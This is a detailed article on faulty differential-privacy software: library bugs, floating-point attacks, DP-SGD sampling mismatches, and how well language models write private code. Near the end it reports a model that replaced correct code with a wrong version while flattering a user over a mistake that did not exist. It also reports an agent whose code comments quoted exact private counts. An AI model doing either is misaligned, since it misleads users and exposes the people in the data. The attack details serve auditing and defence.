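Suppose a program counts the records, doubles the count and passes the result to the Laplace mechanism with a declared sensitivity of 1. The tool first runs the program on three records. When the program calls the mechanism, the tool logs the declared sensitivity, the scale, the input of 6 and the noisy output, say 6.8, and saves the state of the random number generator.

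Then the tool runs the program on four records, and the input to the Laplace mechanism is 8. The tool records this input but does not draw new noise. It returns the old output, 6.8, and restores the generator to its recorded state. Afterwards it compares the two inputs, which differ by 2 although the program declared a sensitivity of 1. The developer learns which call the fault affects.

The frozen output matters in programs with several steps, because a program may legitimately use one noisy result to decide what to measure next. If the two runs drew different noise, they might take different paths for that reason alone. With the output frozen, the only difference outside the noise functions should be the exact answers passed to them. If the program calls a different function or passes a different scale, private data have influenced a step that was supposed to ignore them. Developers can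 also mark other values that must stay the same, such as the number of repetitions in a loop.

This check needs two runs, whereas a test of the final output might need millions, but it assumes that the noise functions are correct. For functions that developers don't trust, an extended version runs each function many times on the inputs recorded in both runs to estimate how much it leaks.

### Three of the bugs

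SmartNoise, a toolkit from Microsoft and the OpenDP project, had a fault in its calculation of covariance, which measures how two columns of data vary together. One extreme record can change a covariance enormously, so the program first forces every value into an allowed range. The sensitivity calculation relies on that range. In simplified form, the code was:

```python
newdata = fill_missing(censor_data(data))
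true_value = covariance(data)
scale = sensitivity / epsilon
return true_value + laplace_noise(scale)
```

The second line uses `data` where it should use `newdata`, so the program cleans the data but then uses the uncleaned version. If all values are already within the range, both versions give the same answer, and a test on such data won't reveal the fault. But suppose the limit is 100 and one person's value is a million in both columns. Each value is 10,000 times the limit, and covariance multiplies values together, so that person can shift the answer by roughly 100 million times as much as the noise allows for. Their presence would be obvious. The auditors found the fault by putting large outliers into the second dataset.

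Synthcity generates artificial datasets that resemble a real one. One of its methods, PrivBayes, publishes noisy tables of how often combinations of values occur, and draws artificial records from them. The code set the scale of the noise like this:

```python
scale = 2 * (n_features - K) / (n_items * epsilon)
```

Here `n_features` is the number of columns, `n_items` is the number of records, and `K` limits how many other columns each column can depend on. With ten columns and `K` at 3, the factor in brackets is 7. If `K` is 10, the factor is zero, so the noise scale is also zero and the program releases the exact frequencies. The program doesn't crash, because adding zero is a valid operation.

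The same method had a second fault. It used a differentially private procedure to choose which columns to link, but then decided whether to keep the link by comparing its exact score with a threshold, so that decision depended on private data with no noise added.

The third bug was in Diffprivlib's linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The user states a lower and an upper bound for each column. For one part of the calculation, the sensitivity is the square of whichever bound is further from zero. The code used the lower bound twice, as in this simplified line:

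```python
sensitivity = max(abs(lower), abs(lower)) ** 2
```

For a column of ages from 0 to 100, the result is 0 when it should be 10,000, and that part of the calculation gets no noise. For a column from −1 to 5, the result is 1 when it should be 25, so the real ε for that part is 25 times too large. The result is correct for a column from −5 to 5, so a developer who tested only columns centred on zero, which are common in machine learning, would never see the mistake. Re:cord-play caught it because the inputs from the two runs differed by more than the sensitivity the code had declared.

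### How serious the other findings were

Some of the remaining violations follow the same patterns. A data generator from MOSTLY AI ran two noisy measurements on certain columns, each at the full ε, but reported the privacy loss from only one. In the Private-PGM library, the code for a method called JAM used a sensitivity smaller than the required 4. The JAM researchers' own program used 4, so somebody seems to have substituted the smaller value when moving the method into the library.

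Others leak something narrower. Opacus, Meta's library for training models privately, calculated a setting from the exact number of training records, which is a secret under add-or-remove. The auditors count this as a violation for small datasets, and say that the leak shrinks as the dataset grows. A user had reported a similar problem more than two years earlier. (Opacus also matters for a different fault, in how training programs pick their batches of data, which belongs to the next section.)

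The dpmm library set each column's range from the largest value in the private data unless the user supplied a range, so a single unusual record could change it. *dpmm* (2025), the paper that introduced the library, claimed "end-to-end" guarantees and described its own privacy audits.

The total of 13 therefore includes both faults that switch the noise off and faults that reveal one fact about the dataset. It also isn't a full count, because the auditors stopped examining each method once they found a fault. They found none in the parts of OpenDP, PipelineDP, Jax Privacy and Google's library that they tested, but they could have missed faults that appear only with datasets or program paths they didn't try.

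In a separate test, they fed the programs infinite values and NaN ("not a number"). A check for whether a value exceeds the limit lets NaN through, because any comparison with NaN comes out false. Of the libraries tested, only Google's handled such values correctly throughout. According to Desfontaines, a single NaN made Diffprivlib's median function return NaN. In a column of people's test results, that output could reveal that someone had not yet been tested.

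The auditors reported their findings privately and gave the maintainers 60 days before publishing details. The published paper still lacks its promised account of how each bug was handled. Erb and Fitzsimons say the maintainers of several libraries have agreed to run the new tests routinely.

### Sums that computers get wrong

The sensitivity can be wrong even when the code and formulas are correct, because computers store numbers in a limited space. *Widespread Underestimation of Sensitivity in Differentially Private Libraries* (Casacuberta, Shoemate and colleagues, 2022) showed that this affected essentially every library it examined. It studied the bounded sum, which forces each person's value into a range from L to U and adds the results. The libraries all set their noise from the sum's theoretical sensitivity, which is the larger of |L| and |U| under add-or-remove and U − L under replace-one.

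Whole numbers can overflow. An 8-bit counter holds values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returns it to 0, so a person who should change the total by 1 changes it by 255 instead. Libraries use 32 or 64 bits, which makes overflow harder to reach, but it can still happen because the analyst often chooses the bounds. In one of the paper's examples with 64-bit numbers, a dataset of 131,073 records was enough to make the sensitivity more than 65,000 times too large.

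Rounding in floating-point sums can leave the noise too small. The common 32-bit format cannot represent 16,777,217, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged. If a dataset holds about 16.8 million ones and 8.4 million twos, adding the ones first gives the correct total of 33,554,432. Adding the twos first brings the sum to 16,777,216, and adding the ones then has no effect. The same data give two totals that differ by nearly 17 million, but the noise is only large enough to hide a difference of 1 or 2.

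Casacuberta and colleagues turned such cases into attacks on libraries from Google, IBM and OpenDP, among others. They built two neighbouring datasets, ran a supposedly private sum on them and guessed from each result which dataset had produced it. In one experiment they guessed wrong in only 3 of 20,000 runs. Had the sum met its promised ε of 0.5, even the best possible guesser would have been wrong about 7,550 times.

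These datasets are contrived and unlikely to occur by accident. The danger is greater in a system that lets outsiders write their own queries, because a query can replace each record's value with a number the attacker chooses. An attacker who knows the order of the records can use this to build such a dataset and make the total depend on one person's secret. An organisation that publishes a fixed set of statistics gives an attacker much less opportunity to do this, but its privacy guarantee is still false.

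The repairs are fairly simple. If the number of records is public, the program can check in advance that no possible total will overflow. It can convert decimals to whole numbers, add the noise to their sum, and convert back only at the end. Shuffling the records at random protects against attacks that depend on their order. The researchers all worked on OpenDP and had found the problem while writing proofs for its code. They began changing the library and gave the other maintainers 30 days' notice. All of the maintainers indicated that they were working on the problem.

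A related flaw in the noise itself has lasted longer. Computers can store only some decimal numbers, so adding noise to 100 and to 101 can produce different sets of possible results. Anyone who sees a result that only 101 could have produced knows that the true answer is 101. Ilya Mironov described this attack in 2012 and proposed rounding the noisy result coarsely and limiting its range. Diffprivlib's developers published a different remedy in 2021. Desfontaines broke it three months later and told them, but says the vulnerable code was still in the library more than three years afterwards. The maintainers replied that they had never meant the library for production use as it stood, and they changed its introductory page to make that clearer.

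## Private training reported under a sampling method that was not used

Noise can also protect the people whose records train a machine-learning model, because someone who has the finished model can sometimes work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. Its ε depends partly on how the program chooses the records for each training step. Many programs choose them one way but calculate ε as if they had used another.

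### The steps of private training

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of records and computes a gradient for each one. A gradient is a list of small changes to the model's settings that would reduce its error on that record. The program then averages the gradients and applies the result to the model.

DP-SGD also clips each gradient g to a maximum length C before adding it to the others:

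clip(g) = g · min(1, C/‖g‖).

Here ‖g‖ is the gradient's length. Gradients no longer than C stay as they are, and the program scales longer ones down to length C. One record can therefore change the sum of the batch's gradients by at most C, which is the sum's sensitivity. The program then adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to each number in the sum, where σ is the noise multiplier, set by the programmer. Finally, it divides by the batch size and updates the model.

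Every step can reveal a little about the records in its batch. Software called a privacy accountant adds up the privacy loss from all the steps and reports the total, ε. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (Che and Xu, 2026) stresses that the accountant computes this figure from formulas rather than measuring it. The figure is therefore reliable only if the program chose its batches the way the formulas assume.

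### Why the formulas need independent draws

The usual formulas for privacy loss assume Poisson sampling, in which the program randomly decides at every step, separately for each record, whether to include it in the batch. With 10,000 records and an average batch of 100, each record has a 1% chance of entering each batch. The adversary doesn't know which batches a given record entered, and this uncertainty reduces the privacy loss from each step.

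Let P₀ be the probability of some result when the record is not in the batch, and P₁ the probability when it is. If the step is ε-private for the records in its batch, P₁ is at most exp(ε) · P₀. When the record enters with probability q, the overall probability of the result is

(1 − q) · P₀ + q · P₁ ≤ (1 + q(exp(ε) − 1)) · P₀.

The step's ε therefore falls to ln(1 + q(exp(ε) − 1)). For a step with ε = 1 and a 1% chance of entry, that is about 0.017. (For normally distributed noise, accountants use sharper formulas that include δ, but the saving arises in the same way.)

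The argument requires records to be sampled independently, because P₀ has to be the same whether the record missed the batch or was never in the dataset. That fails if the batch size is fixed, since another record then fills the place of the one that missed the batch. Sampling must also be independent between steps. The chance q must stay the same whatever earlier steps revealed, so that the accountant can treat each step separately and add up the privacy losses.

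Most training programs shuffle the records and cut them into equal batches instead. In Python, with `rng` as the random number generator, the two methods look like this:

```python
# Poisson sampling: a new draw for every record at every step
batch = [r for r in records if rng.random() < 100 / len(records)]

# Shuffling: one random order, cut into equal batches
rng.shuffle(records)
batches = [records[i:i + 100] for i in range(0, len(records), 100)]
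```

With shuffling, each record appears exactly once per epoch, or pass through the data. If an epoch has 100 batches and an adversary can rule out the first 99, the record must be in the last one. In 100 steps of Poisson sampling at a 1% rate, a record has a 37% chance of never appearing and a 26% chance of appearing more than once.

Programmers have good practical reasons to shuffle. Poisson sampling fetches records from all over the dataset at every step, which is slow when the data do not fit in memory. Its batches also vary in size, which slows down much training software, and Google's TPU chips require fixed sizes. Ordinary training already uses shuffling, so a developer can add clipping and noise to an existing program without changing the rest.

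The 2016 paper that introduced DP-SGD also assumed a sampling method it did not use. It explains that in practice it permuted the examples and divided them into groups, but assumed independent picks "for ease of analysis". *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) quotes this explanation. A 2023 survey by Natalia Ponomareva and colleagues calls the practice "common, though inaccurate".

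### How far apart the two methods can be

Chua and colleagues found a case in which the other records reveal which batch contains the target. Suppose batches hold 100 records and every record except the target contributes −1. Each batch without the target then sums to −100, while the target's batch sums to −98 because the target contributes +1. For comparison, they replace the target with a blank record that contributes 0, and that batch sums to −99.

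One batch stands out whether its total is −98 or −99. Once the adversary has found it, they only have to tell those two totals apart, almost as if nobody had shuffled the data. The noise hides the batch poorly when σ is small. At σ = 0.5, noise raises a batch's total by 2 or more only about once in 30,000 batches. Under Poisson sampling, the number of other records in a batch is independent of whether the target is in it, so the adversary can't use that number to find the target.

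For one epoch of 10,000 steps at σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, Chua and colleagues calculated that ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Leaving δ aside, one person's data could make a result more than 59,000 times as likely with shuffling, compared with at most about 7 times with Poisson sampling. But Poisson sampling can leak more than shuffling when the noise is so small that ε is large under both methods.

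### What an audit measured

In *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024) tested whether the gap appears under settings used in practice. They attacked shuffled training many times and used the attack's error rates to calculate the smallest ε that could explain its success.

Annamalai and colleagues tested 101 combinations of settings from two published projects, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image researchers had disclosed that they shuffled the data while reporting ε for Poisson sampling. The language-model researchers had not mentioned shuffling, but their code used PyTorch's standard data loader to shuffle the records. About two-thirds of the settings showed a substantial gap between the claimed and measured ε. In the worst case, a claimed ε of 3.00 was at least 12.73. At the other end, one image setting with a claimed ε of 6.24 came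 out at 6.39.

These measurements come from a simplified simulation in which the adversary controls every record's contribution, not from attacks on the published models. Annamalai and colleagues also trained real models, including a small classifier on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers. Here the adversary could see the model after every step but set only the target's gradient and one other gradient in each batch. For a claimed ε of 1.0, they measured 3.46 with batches of 100 and 0.96 with batches of 1,000.

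The second result does not show that the claim holds for large batches, because an audit gives only a lower bound on ε. The researchers think the gradients of the other records interfered with their attack, and that about a billion observations might reveal larger gaps than the million they used. When the adversary could set only the target's gradient, the measured ε stayed below the claimed ε in every setting.

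Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps often appear only with small batches and relatively strong adversaries, but they reply that differential privacy has to hold in all settings and against the worst-case adversary. They are right about what a claim of differential privacy requires, and a developer who wants to promise less can state a weaker guarantee. The adversary's strength still matters to people whose records trained an existing model, because few real attackers can plant gradients during training.

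Training leaks more about individual records when the data is only partly shuffled than when it is fully shuffled. Some programs shuffle only within a buffer, a limited stretch of the data held in memory, so a record near the start of the file always lands in an early batch. With 10,000 records, a buffer of 1,000 and a claimed ε of 0.1, the audit measured an ε of 0.29, compared with 0.09 for complete shuffling.

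Other programs cut the data into batches first and then shuffle the batches, which takes only a swap of two calls:

```python
dataset.shuffle(10_000).batch(100)   # shuffles the records
dataset.batch(100).shuffle(10_000)   # shuffles the finished batches
```

With the second line, records that are next to each other in the file always share a batch, so an adversary who recognises the target's neighbours can identify the target's batch. The audit measured an ε of 1.00, ten times the claimed 0.1, although only the strongest adversary could exploit the mistake. Annamalai and colleagues searched public code on GitHub and found the swapped order in about 290 files, against 10,800 with the usual order, or 2.6% of the total. These files were in projects for ordinary training, where there is no privacy guarantee to break, but the swap becomes dangerous when someone adds DP-SGD to such a program.

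### Methods that match their formulas

A developer who shuffles can already report a valid ε by using the exact formula for records taken in a fixed order, because shuffling never leaks more than a fixed order does. In the example with σ at 0.5, the formula gives an ε of 10.997, only slightly above the lower bound for shuffling. At σ = 1.3, it gives about 3.6, but Chua and colleagues' lower bound is 0.26, and the true ε lies somewhere between the two. According to Che and Xu, a tight calculation for shuffling was still an open problem in September 2026.

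*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves that one epoch of M shuffled batches cannot give strong privacy if the noise level σ is below 1/√(2 ln M). For 10,000 batches the threshold is 0.23, and below it the best adversary can correctly tell, at least 73% of the time, whether a record was used. A σ above the threshold does not guarantee strong privacy, as the example with σ at 0.5 shows. Poisson sampling has the same limit up to a constant factor, so switching to it does not remove the need for noise.

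Developers can also change the program to fit the formulas. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) made Poisson sampling practical for large datasets by fixing a maximum batch size. The method pads small batches with dummy records of zero weight, drops surplus records from the rare batches that are too large, and adds a small correction to δ. On a dataset of about 46 million advertising records, models trained this way were about as accurate as those trained with shuffling at the same noise level. This removes much of the excuse for shuffling while reporting guarantees calculated for Poisson sampling, but it also means that an accuracy test would not reveal the mismatch.

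*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method nearly as simple as shuffling. Each record is assigned to one batch at random, independently of the other records. It still appears exactly once per epoch, but batch sizes vary, so knowing which batches the other records are in no longer reveals which batch it is in. In practical settings, the privacy is similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

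A more general version, random allocation, assigns each record to a fixed number of randomly chosen steps. Che and Xu call it the leading candidate to replace Poisson sampling, but prove that developers cannot simply reuse the Poisson formulas for it. At the usual small values of δ, those formulas often give the right ε for a single training run, but the total may be invalid if the accountant combines several runs. Researchers are therefore building separate accountants. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) looks for a quicker calculation, and *Counting on Dummies* (2026) extends the analysis to batches with a maximum size.

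Opacus is an exception among the software libraries because it offers Poisson sampling with matching formulas, though this works well only for data that the program can read quickly in any order. TensorFlow Privacy has a function that includes a reminder of the Poisson assumption when it reports ε. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) still describes shuffling as the method that deployed programs use.

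### Clipping after the division

A program that samples correctly can still clip incorrectly. In 2022 Timothy Stevens and colleagues published a variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping, which clips inside each layer of a neural network. On MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, their program reached 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21.

Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) refuted the claim in *Debugging Differential Privacy*. They trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. Their attack guessed that a model had been trained with the image if the model's error on it was below a threshold. It made this guess for 4,922 of the models trained with the image and 174 of those trained without it. If ε were 0.21, there should have been at most about 216 correct guesses for 174 false alarms. After allowing for chance, Tramèr and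 colleagues concluded with near certainty that the real ε was above 2.79. Training a thousand models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claimed figure.

The cause was a division in the wrong place. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) sets out the correct calculation and this kind of mistake, here with B as the batch size:

correct: (1/B) · Σ clip(gᵢ) + noise

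faulty: Σ clip(gᵢ/B) + noise

In the correct version, one record can shift the result by at most C/B, where C is the clipping limit and B is the batch size. The faulty version divides by B before it clips, so one record can shift the result by as much as C. Stevens and colleagues' program still set its noise for C/B, so with batches of 4,096 records, the noise was 4,096 times too small.

The mistake is easy to make because the usual error function averages over the batch, so the division happens before the programmer's clipping code runs. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two earlier programs with very similar mistakes. They suggest a simple check that the gradient of a whole batch is never longer than B times the declared sensitivity, which the program failed. Stevens and colleagues accepted the finding and began increasing the noise. With the sensitivity corrected, the program passed the check,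 but the model became much less accurate.

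## What language models get right and wrong about differential privacy

People, many of them specialists, wrote the faulty programs in the last two sections. Language models now write such programs too, often for users who can't check the result. Writing them correctly requires knowing how much noise a method needs and applying that knowledge on every line that touches the data. Researchers have tested models' knowledge far more thoroughly than their ability to apply it.

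### Judging whether an algorithm is private

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested language models' knowledge of differential privacy with *DPrivBench*, a set of 713 yes-or-no questions about whether a given procedure meets a given privacy guarantee.

Of these, 588 cover textbook methods. The researchers combined 49 functions with six ways of adding noise and wrote a true and a false version of each combination. The functions range from the sum of n numbers between 0 and 1, which has sensitivity Δ = 1, to the sum of the numbers' distances from their average, which has Δ = 2(n − 1)/n.

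The two versions differ only in the amount of noise. For the Laplace mechanism, one version adds noise of the correct scale, Δ/ε, and the other adds half as much. A model that recognises the mechanism and always answers yes gets half the questions right, which is no better than guessing.

GPT-5 answered 99.5% of the textbook questions correctly at high reasoning effort, but only 73.6% at minimal effort. Gemini 3 Pro reached 92.3%, and the best open model, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 84.1%. All eleven models together averaged 96.6% on the Laplace mechanism and 57.0% on a close relative of it.

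### Picking the largest noisy value

A related mechanism is called report noisy max. Suppose a service wants to announce which of two features its users prefer without publishing the vote counts. It adds Laplace noise to each count and names the feature with the larger result. One person can change each count by at most 1, so Δ is 1. Many models accepted noise of scale Δ/ε, the same scale used when publishing a single count.

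The benchmark requires twice that scale because it uses the replace-one definition of neighbours. A user who switches from feature A to feature B lowers one count by 1 and raises the other by 1, so the gap between them changes by 2.

At ε = 1, the guarantee lets one user's vote change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 2.72. If A and B are tied at 10 votes each, A has a 50% chance of winning. After one user switches from A to B, the counts are 9 and 11. With noise of scale 1, A's chance falls to 13.5%, a factor of 3.7, which exceeds the limit. With scale 2, it falls to 27.6%, a factor of 1.8. If A is already far behind, the factor for scale 1 approaches 7.4, so the real ε is 2.

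A model that treats the smaller scale as sufficient answers yes to both versions of every question. Most models scored close to 50% on this mechanism, though GPT-5 at high effort scored 99.8%. Showing GPT-5 one example with the correct scale raised its score at minimal effort from 57.3% to 73.7%.

Doubling the noise scale isn't always necessary. When neighboring datasets differ by adding or removing one record, only one count changes and the gap moves by 1, so the smaller scale is enough. On a related question, GPT-5 at high effort correctly worked out why the factor of two could be dropped.

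### Algorithms from research papers

The other 125 questions come from research papers. Wang and colleagues made false versions by changing one step of an algorithm, one of its assumptions or the guarantee claimed for it. The right answer is no for 83 of the questions, so always answering no would score 66%. GPT-5.5 scored 88.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 87.5%, both without tools. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and later models may well do better.

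When a model checks a design, the most worrying error is approving a flawed algorithm. GPT-5.5's scores imply that it approved about 9 of the 83 flawed algorithms in an average run, and that about one in five of its approvals was wrong. It scored 76% on the nine questions about DP-SGD, the training method in the previous section.

Nearly every model failed a question about separate analyses of several groups of people. If no person belongs to two groups, the total privacy loss is the largest ε of any one analysis. The altered question rules out overlap only between consecutive groups, so the same person could be in the first and third groups, and the losses from those two analyses would add up. Of the strongest models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro detected this possibility, in one of five attempts. The wording may have caused the errors, since the question also calls the groups a "partition", which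 normally means that they don't overlap.

The benchmark's answer to another hard question looks doubtful. The question describes an algorithm that estimates an average but leaves the last record out of the sum. Wang and colleagues say that this doubles the sensitivity under add-or-remove. But if the records keep their order, adding or removing one changes the sum by at most one record's value, just as in the standard algorithm, so the models that answered yes would be right. The benchmark's answer holds only if the order can also change, so that the sum leaves out a different record.

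Models also added assumptions that a question had deliberately left out. One way to train a model privately is to find the best parameters and add noise to them, which works if the noise is scaled to how far one person's data can move those parameters. Two questions gave only how much one person's data can change the error that training minimises, which doesn't limit how far the parameters move. On one of them, GPT-5 at high effort wrote that the literal reading gives no privacy guarantee, but still answered yes based on the usual meaning.

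Proving a guarantee is much harder than judging one. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could prove theorems from recent papers. GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest effort, produced an accepted proof within five runs for 94 of 398 theorems, but for only 2 of the 33 on differential privacy. At its overall rate, it would have proved about eight of the 33.

All these tests use prose and mathematical notation rather than programs, so a model could answer every DPrivBench question correctly and still pass the wrong variable to a noise function.

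### Fifteen programs by GPT-4o

There is much less evidence about code. In *DPCheatSheet*, Chu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write fifteen programs. Five calculated averages, five calculated z-scores (which measure how far a value lies from the average) and five performed analysis of variance, which tests whether several groups have different averages. The requests stated whose data needed protection, which datasets counted as neighbours and a total ε of 1.

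None of the fifteen programs was differentially private. The researchers sorted the faults into five types, and some programs had more than one.

| Mistake | Example from the generated code | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| Total ε exceeded | The program spends ε = 1 on each of seven product types, so someone who used all seven has a total loss of 7 | 8 |
| Wrong sensitivity | `sensitivity = 1`, for an average that one person can shift by up to 7 | 5 |
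| Setting taken from private data | `sensitivity = 7 / len(clipped_counts)`, where the exact number of records is itself private | 3 |
| Only part of the calculation protected | `private_sum / true_count`, where the sum has noise but the count does not | 3 |
| Needlessly noisy result | The program adds noise to the average, although adding it to the sum and the count separately would be more accurate | 2 |

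The last mistake costs accuracy, not privacy. The other four also occur in the human-written libraries that *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* audited.

Next, the researchers gave GPT-4o the list of mistakes, with code examples, and told it to check its own work. It repaired all five programs that computed averages but none of the other ten. Nine of those ten either still exceeded the total ε or now exceeded it for the first time. To find this mistake, a model has to add up the privacy losses from every release in the program rather than inspect one line.

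The study tested GPT-4o, which is now an old model, and left out ready-made privacy libraries, so the model's failure on all fifteen programs is weak evidence of how often current models fail. The study does show which mistakes to look for, and that a detailed request did not prevent them.

### Novices and experts with the same assistant

The same researchers watched nine people use ChatGPT, with no time limit, to find which product types had above-average error rates without exposing any user. Six were students who had never written differentially private code. The other three, a professor and two doctoral students, worked on the subject. All six novices ended up with programs that broke the privacy settings they had stated, while all three experts succeeded, even when ChatGPT's first attempt was wrong.

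One novice asked ChatGPT to "propose a solution using differential privacy". When requests were this vague, the model chose ε itself and sometimes described its solution as protecting each user's whole history while calculating the sensitivity for a single logged event. The experts' first requests were also vague, but they noticed the mismatch. One told ChatGPT that its code was good for protecting events and asked it to protect users instead. Another novice saw that the noisy result was close to the exact one and wondered whether the noise protected anybody, but didn't know how to find out.

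Chu and colleagues then tried to teach novices what the experts did. They split 24 students into two equal groups. One group took a new course, in which they watched an expert correct a model's code and practised on faulty examples. The other had a conventional video, handout and quiz. Both groups were then asked to find five mistakes in two programs written by ChatGPT. The first group found 66.7% of the mistakes and the second found 15.0%. The new course had an advantage in this comparison because it took twice as long and taught the same five types of mistake that were in the test.

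Even in the better group, only 3 of 12 students noticed that one program exceeded the total ε. Several assumed that results for different product types couldn't involve the same person, much like the models that missed the overlapping groups in DPrivBench.

Five students from this group came back at least three days later to write a private analysis of their own choice with ChatGPT. They fixed 63.3% of the errors on average, and two of the five finished with a valid program. One of the others found the output too noisy, tried alternatives until the results were steadier, and kept a version that used the full ε twice.

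### A privacy engineer's experience

Damien Desfontaines, the critic of Diffprivlib, now reviews privacy software as an independent consultant, including software that clients built with language models. In *Observations on LLMs for privacy work*, he writes that he expected terrible designs but was mostly pleasantly surprised. The models recommended differential privacy where it made sense, and the features they designed were roughly right. He always found gaps that the client could not have spotted, some potentially severe, but he never had to tell anyone to start again.

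The code was worse. When models wrote privacy-critical code without careful supervision, Desfontaines found it "always flawed", with both basic and subtle mistakes. In one case, a model wrote correct code on the first try, but when he asked a naive question about it, the model apologised, praised him for finding a mistake and replaced the code with an incorrect version. He also saw false statements in code comments, which the next agent to read the file took as fact.

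Some comments leaked data themselves. Claude Code had filled a program with justifications for its choices, and some of them quoted accuracy figures that it had calculated directly from the raw data. In the reset service, such a comment might look like this:

```python
# EPSILON = 0.5 is accurate enough: published 1,002, true count 1,000
```

Anyone who can read the source code now has the exact count, however well the program protects the published count. Testing the program's output would not reveal the leak, because comments don't affect the output.

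Desfontaines suspects that how agents test their work is part of the problem. After a small change, an agent may rerun the whole script in ten configurations to confirm that the output is identical. These reruns catch many ordinary bugs, but he considers them almost useless for privacy, where the reviewer has to think like an attacker.

He found models good at the work around the privacy-critical code, such as measuring accuracy, tracking experiments, comparing methods and speeding up programs. In one project, Claude Code rewrote a slow training stage in a way he could not understand. He accepted the rewrite because it ran outside the privacy-critical part, and he could measure whether it was faster and equally accurate. He had first made the critical part as small as possible and checked it line by line, which he says models don't do unprompted.

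He would like models to use well-designed privacy libraries, but says that they often rewrite everything from scratch when a library lacks a feature. (People struggle with these libraries too: Mahankali and Hallett, in *Usability Issues in Differential Privacy Libraries*, attributed 31.5% of 2,021 reported issues to incorrect use.)

Desfontaines calls his evidence anecdotal, and his clients are people who thought to hire a reviewer. Designs by people who never ask for help may be worse.

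### Is the weak point knowledge or application?

For common methods, failing to apply knowledge looks like a bigger problem than lacking it. GPT-5 scored 26 percentage points higher on the same textbook questions when it spent more effort, so at low effort it often failed to use what it knew. The same kind of assistant gave Desfontaines's clients sensible designs but faulty code.

Part of that contrast may come from judging designs and programs by different standards, as he suggests. A design with a small flaw is still a useful plan, but the same flaw in a program may remove its guarantee entirely.

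Models also have gaps in their knowledge of less common methods. Many failed to give the correct noise scale for report noisy max, and supplying the relevant theorem raised scores on the 18 hardest research questions in DPrivBench.

Repeated review can partly offset both weaknesses. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system in which some agents write proofs and code and others criticise them. The system found an error in a published privacy proof and supported the finding with a three-item counterexample. It also designed an improved method for publishing common phrases from private texts.

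The system rejected a shortcut that would publish a phrase more readily if it occurs in the data. With that shortcut, removing one person's data could make a result more than 651 times less likely, compared with at most 1.2 times under a rule that treats all phrases the same.

Nearly all early drafts had substantial problems, such as bugs, incomplete proofs or exaggerated claims, and most results took about ten rounds of review. Kulkarni still regards checking as the main bottleneck, because agreement among reviewing agents does not prove that the code is private.

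To separate what a model knows from what it can apply, researchers would have to ask one current model to judge an algorithm, have it write the program, and then audit that program. Comparing GPT-5's 99.5% with GPT-4o's fifteen failures can't separate the two, because GPT-4o is an older model and did not take the DPrivBench test.

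## How often AI-written code works but is insecure, and what changes the rate

Most research on AI-written code counts security failures of every kind together, so the totals don't show how often a model replaces a secure method with a look-alike. The studies of random numbers and privacy noise tried to measure that, but the general experiments are much larger, and they show how the failure rate changes with the model, the wording of the request and the library the code calls.

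### The functionality-security gap

Suppose a model writes the password-reset service ten times. Eight of the programs pass their functional tests, and five of those eight also withstand a set of test attacks. The functionality-security gap is the share of programs that pass the functional tests minus the share that pass both kinds of test. Here it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, meaning that three programs in ten work but are insecure.

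The two broken programs don't count as secure, even if every attack on them fails. Otherwise a model could get a perfect security score by writing programs that do nothing.

The gap can stay the same even when the model improves. If a later version gets all ten programs working and seven of them secure, the gap is still 0.3, but two more programs are secure, and the chance that a working program is insecure has fallen from 3 in 8 to 3 in 10.

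Researchers also ask whether a model can produce at least one secure program in several attempts. If b of n sample programs pass both kinds of test, the chance that a random choice of k samples includes at least one of them is

1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With one attempt, this is simply b/n. With 100 samples of which only two are secure, one attempt succeeds 2% of the time, but 50 attempts succeed 75% of the time. A score for 50 attempts therefore shows what a model is able to write, while a score for one attempt shows what a developer who accepts the first answer will get. The figures below are for one attempt unless stated otherwise.

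### Thirty-two models on the same tasks

In 2021 Hammond Pearce and colleagues found that about 40% of the programs GitHub Copilot wrote for security-relevant tasks were vulnerable. Copilot then ran on a far weaker model than today's, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026), in *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, measured the gap between working and secure code for 32 models from seven developers. Each model wrote 100 solutions to each of 119 tasks, 380,800 programs in total. The tasks come from CWEval, a benchmark in which the model completes a single function in C, C++, Go, JavaScript or Python. Each task involves a security-relevant operation, but its description never mentions security. One set of tests checks whether the function works, and another runs it on an input designed to exploit a security weakness.

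Among the newest flagship models, the gap ranged from 0.13 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.28 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In every family, the newest flagship wrote more programs that were both working and secure than the oldest one. The gap also narrowed significantly in every family, either for one attempt or for fifty, but it didn't close in any of them.

Google's models progressed much like the model in the reset-service example. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, passed the functional tests 69% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 94% of the time. The share of programs that were both working and secure rose about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%, so the gap between the two rates barely changed. But the chance that a working program was insecure fell from about 44% to 30%.

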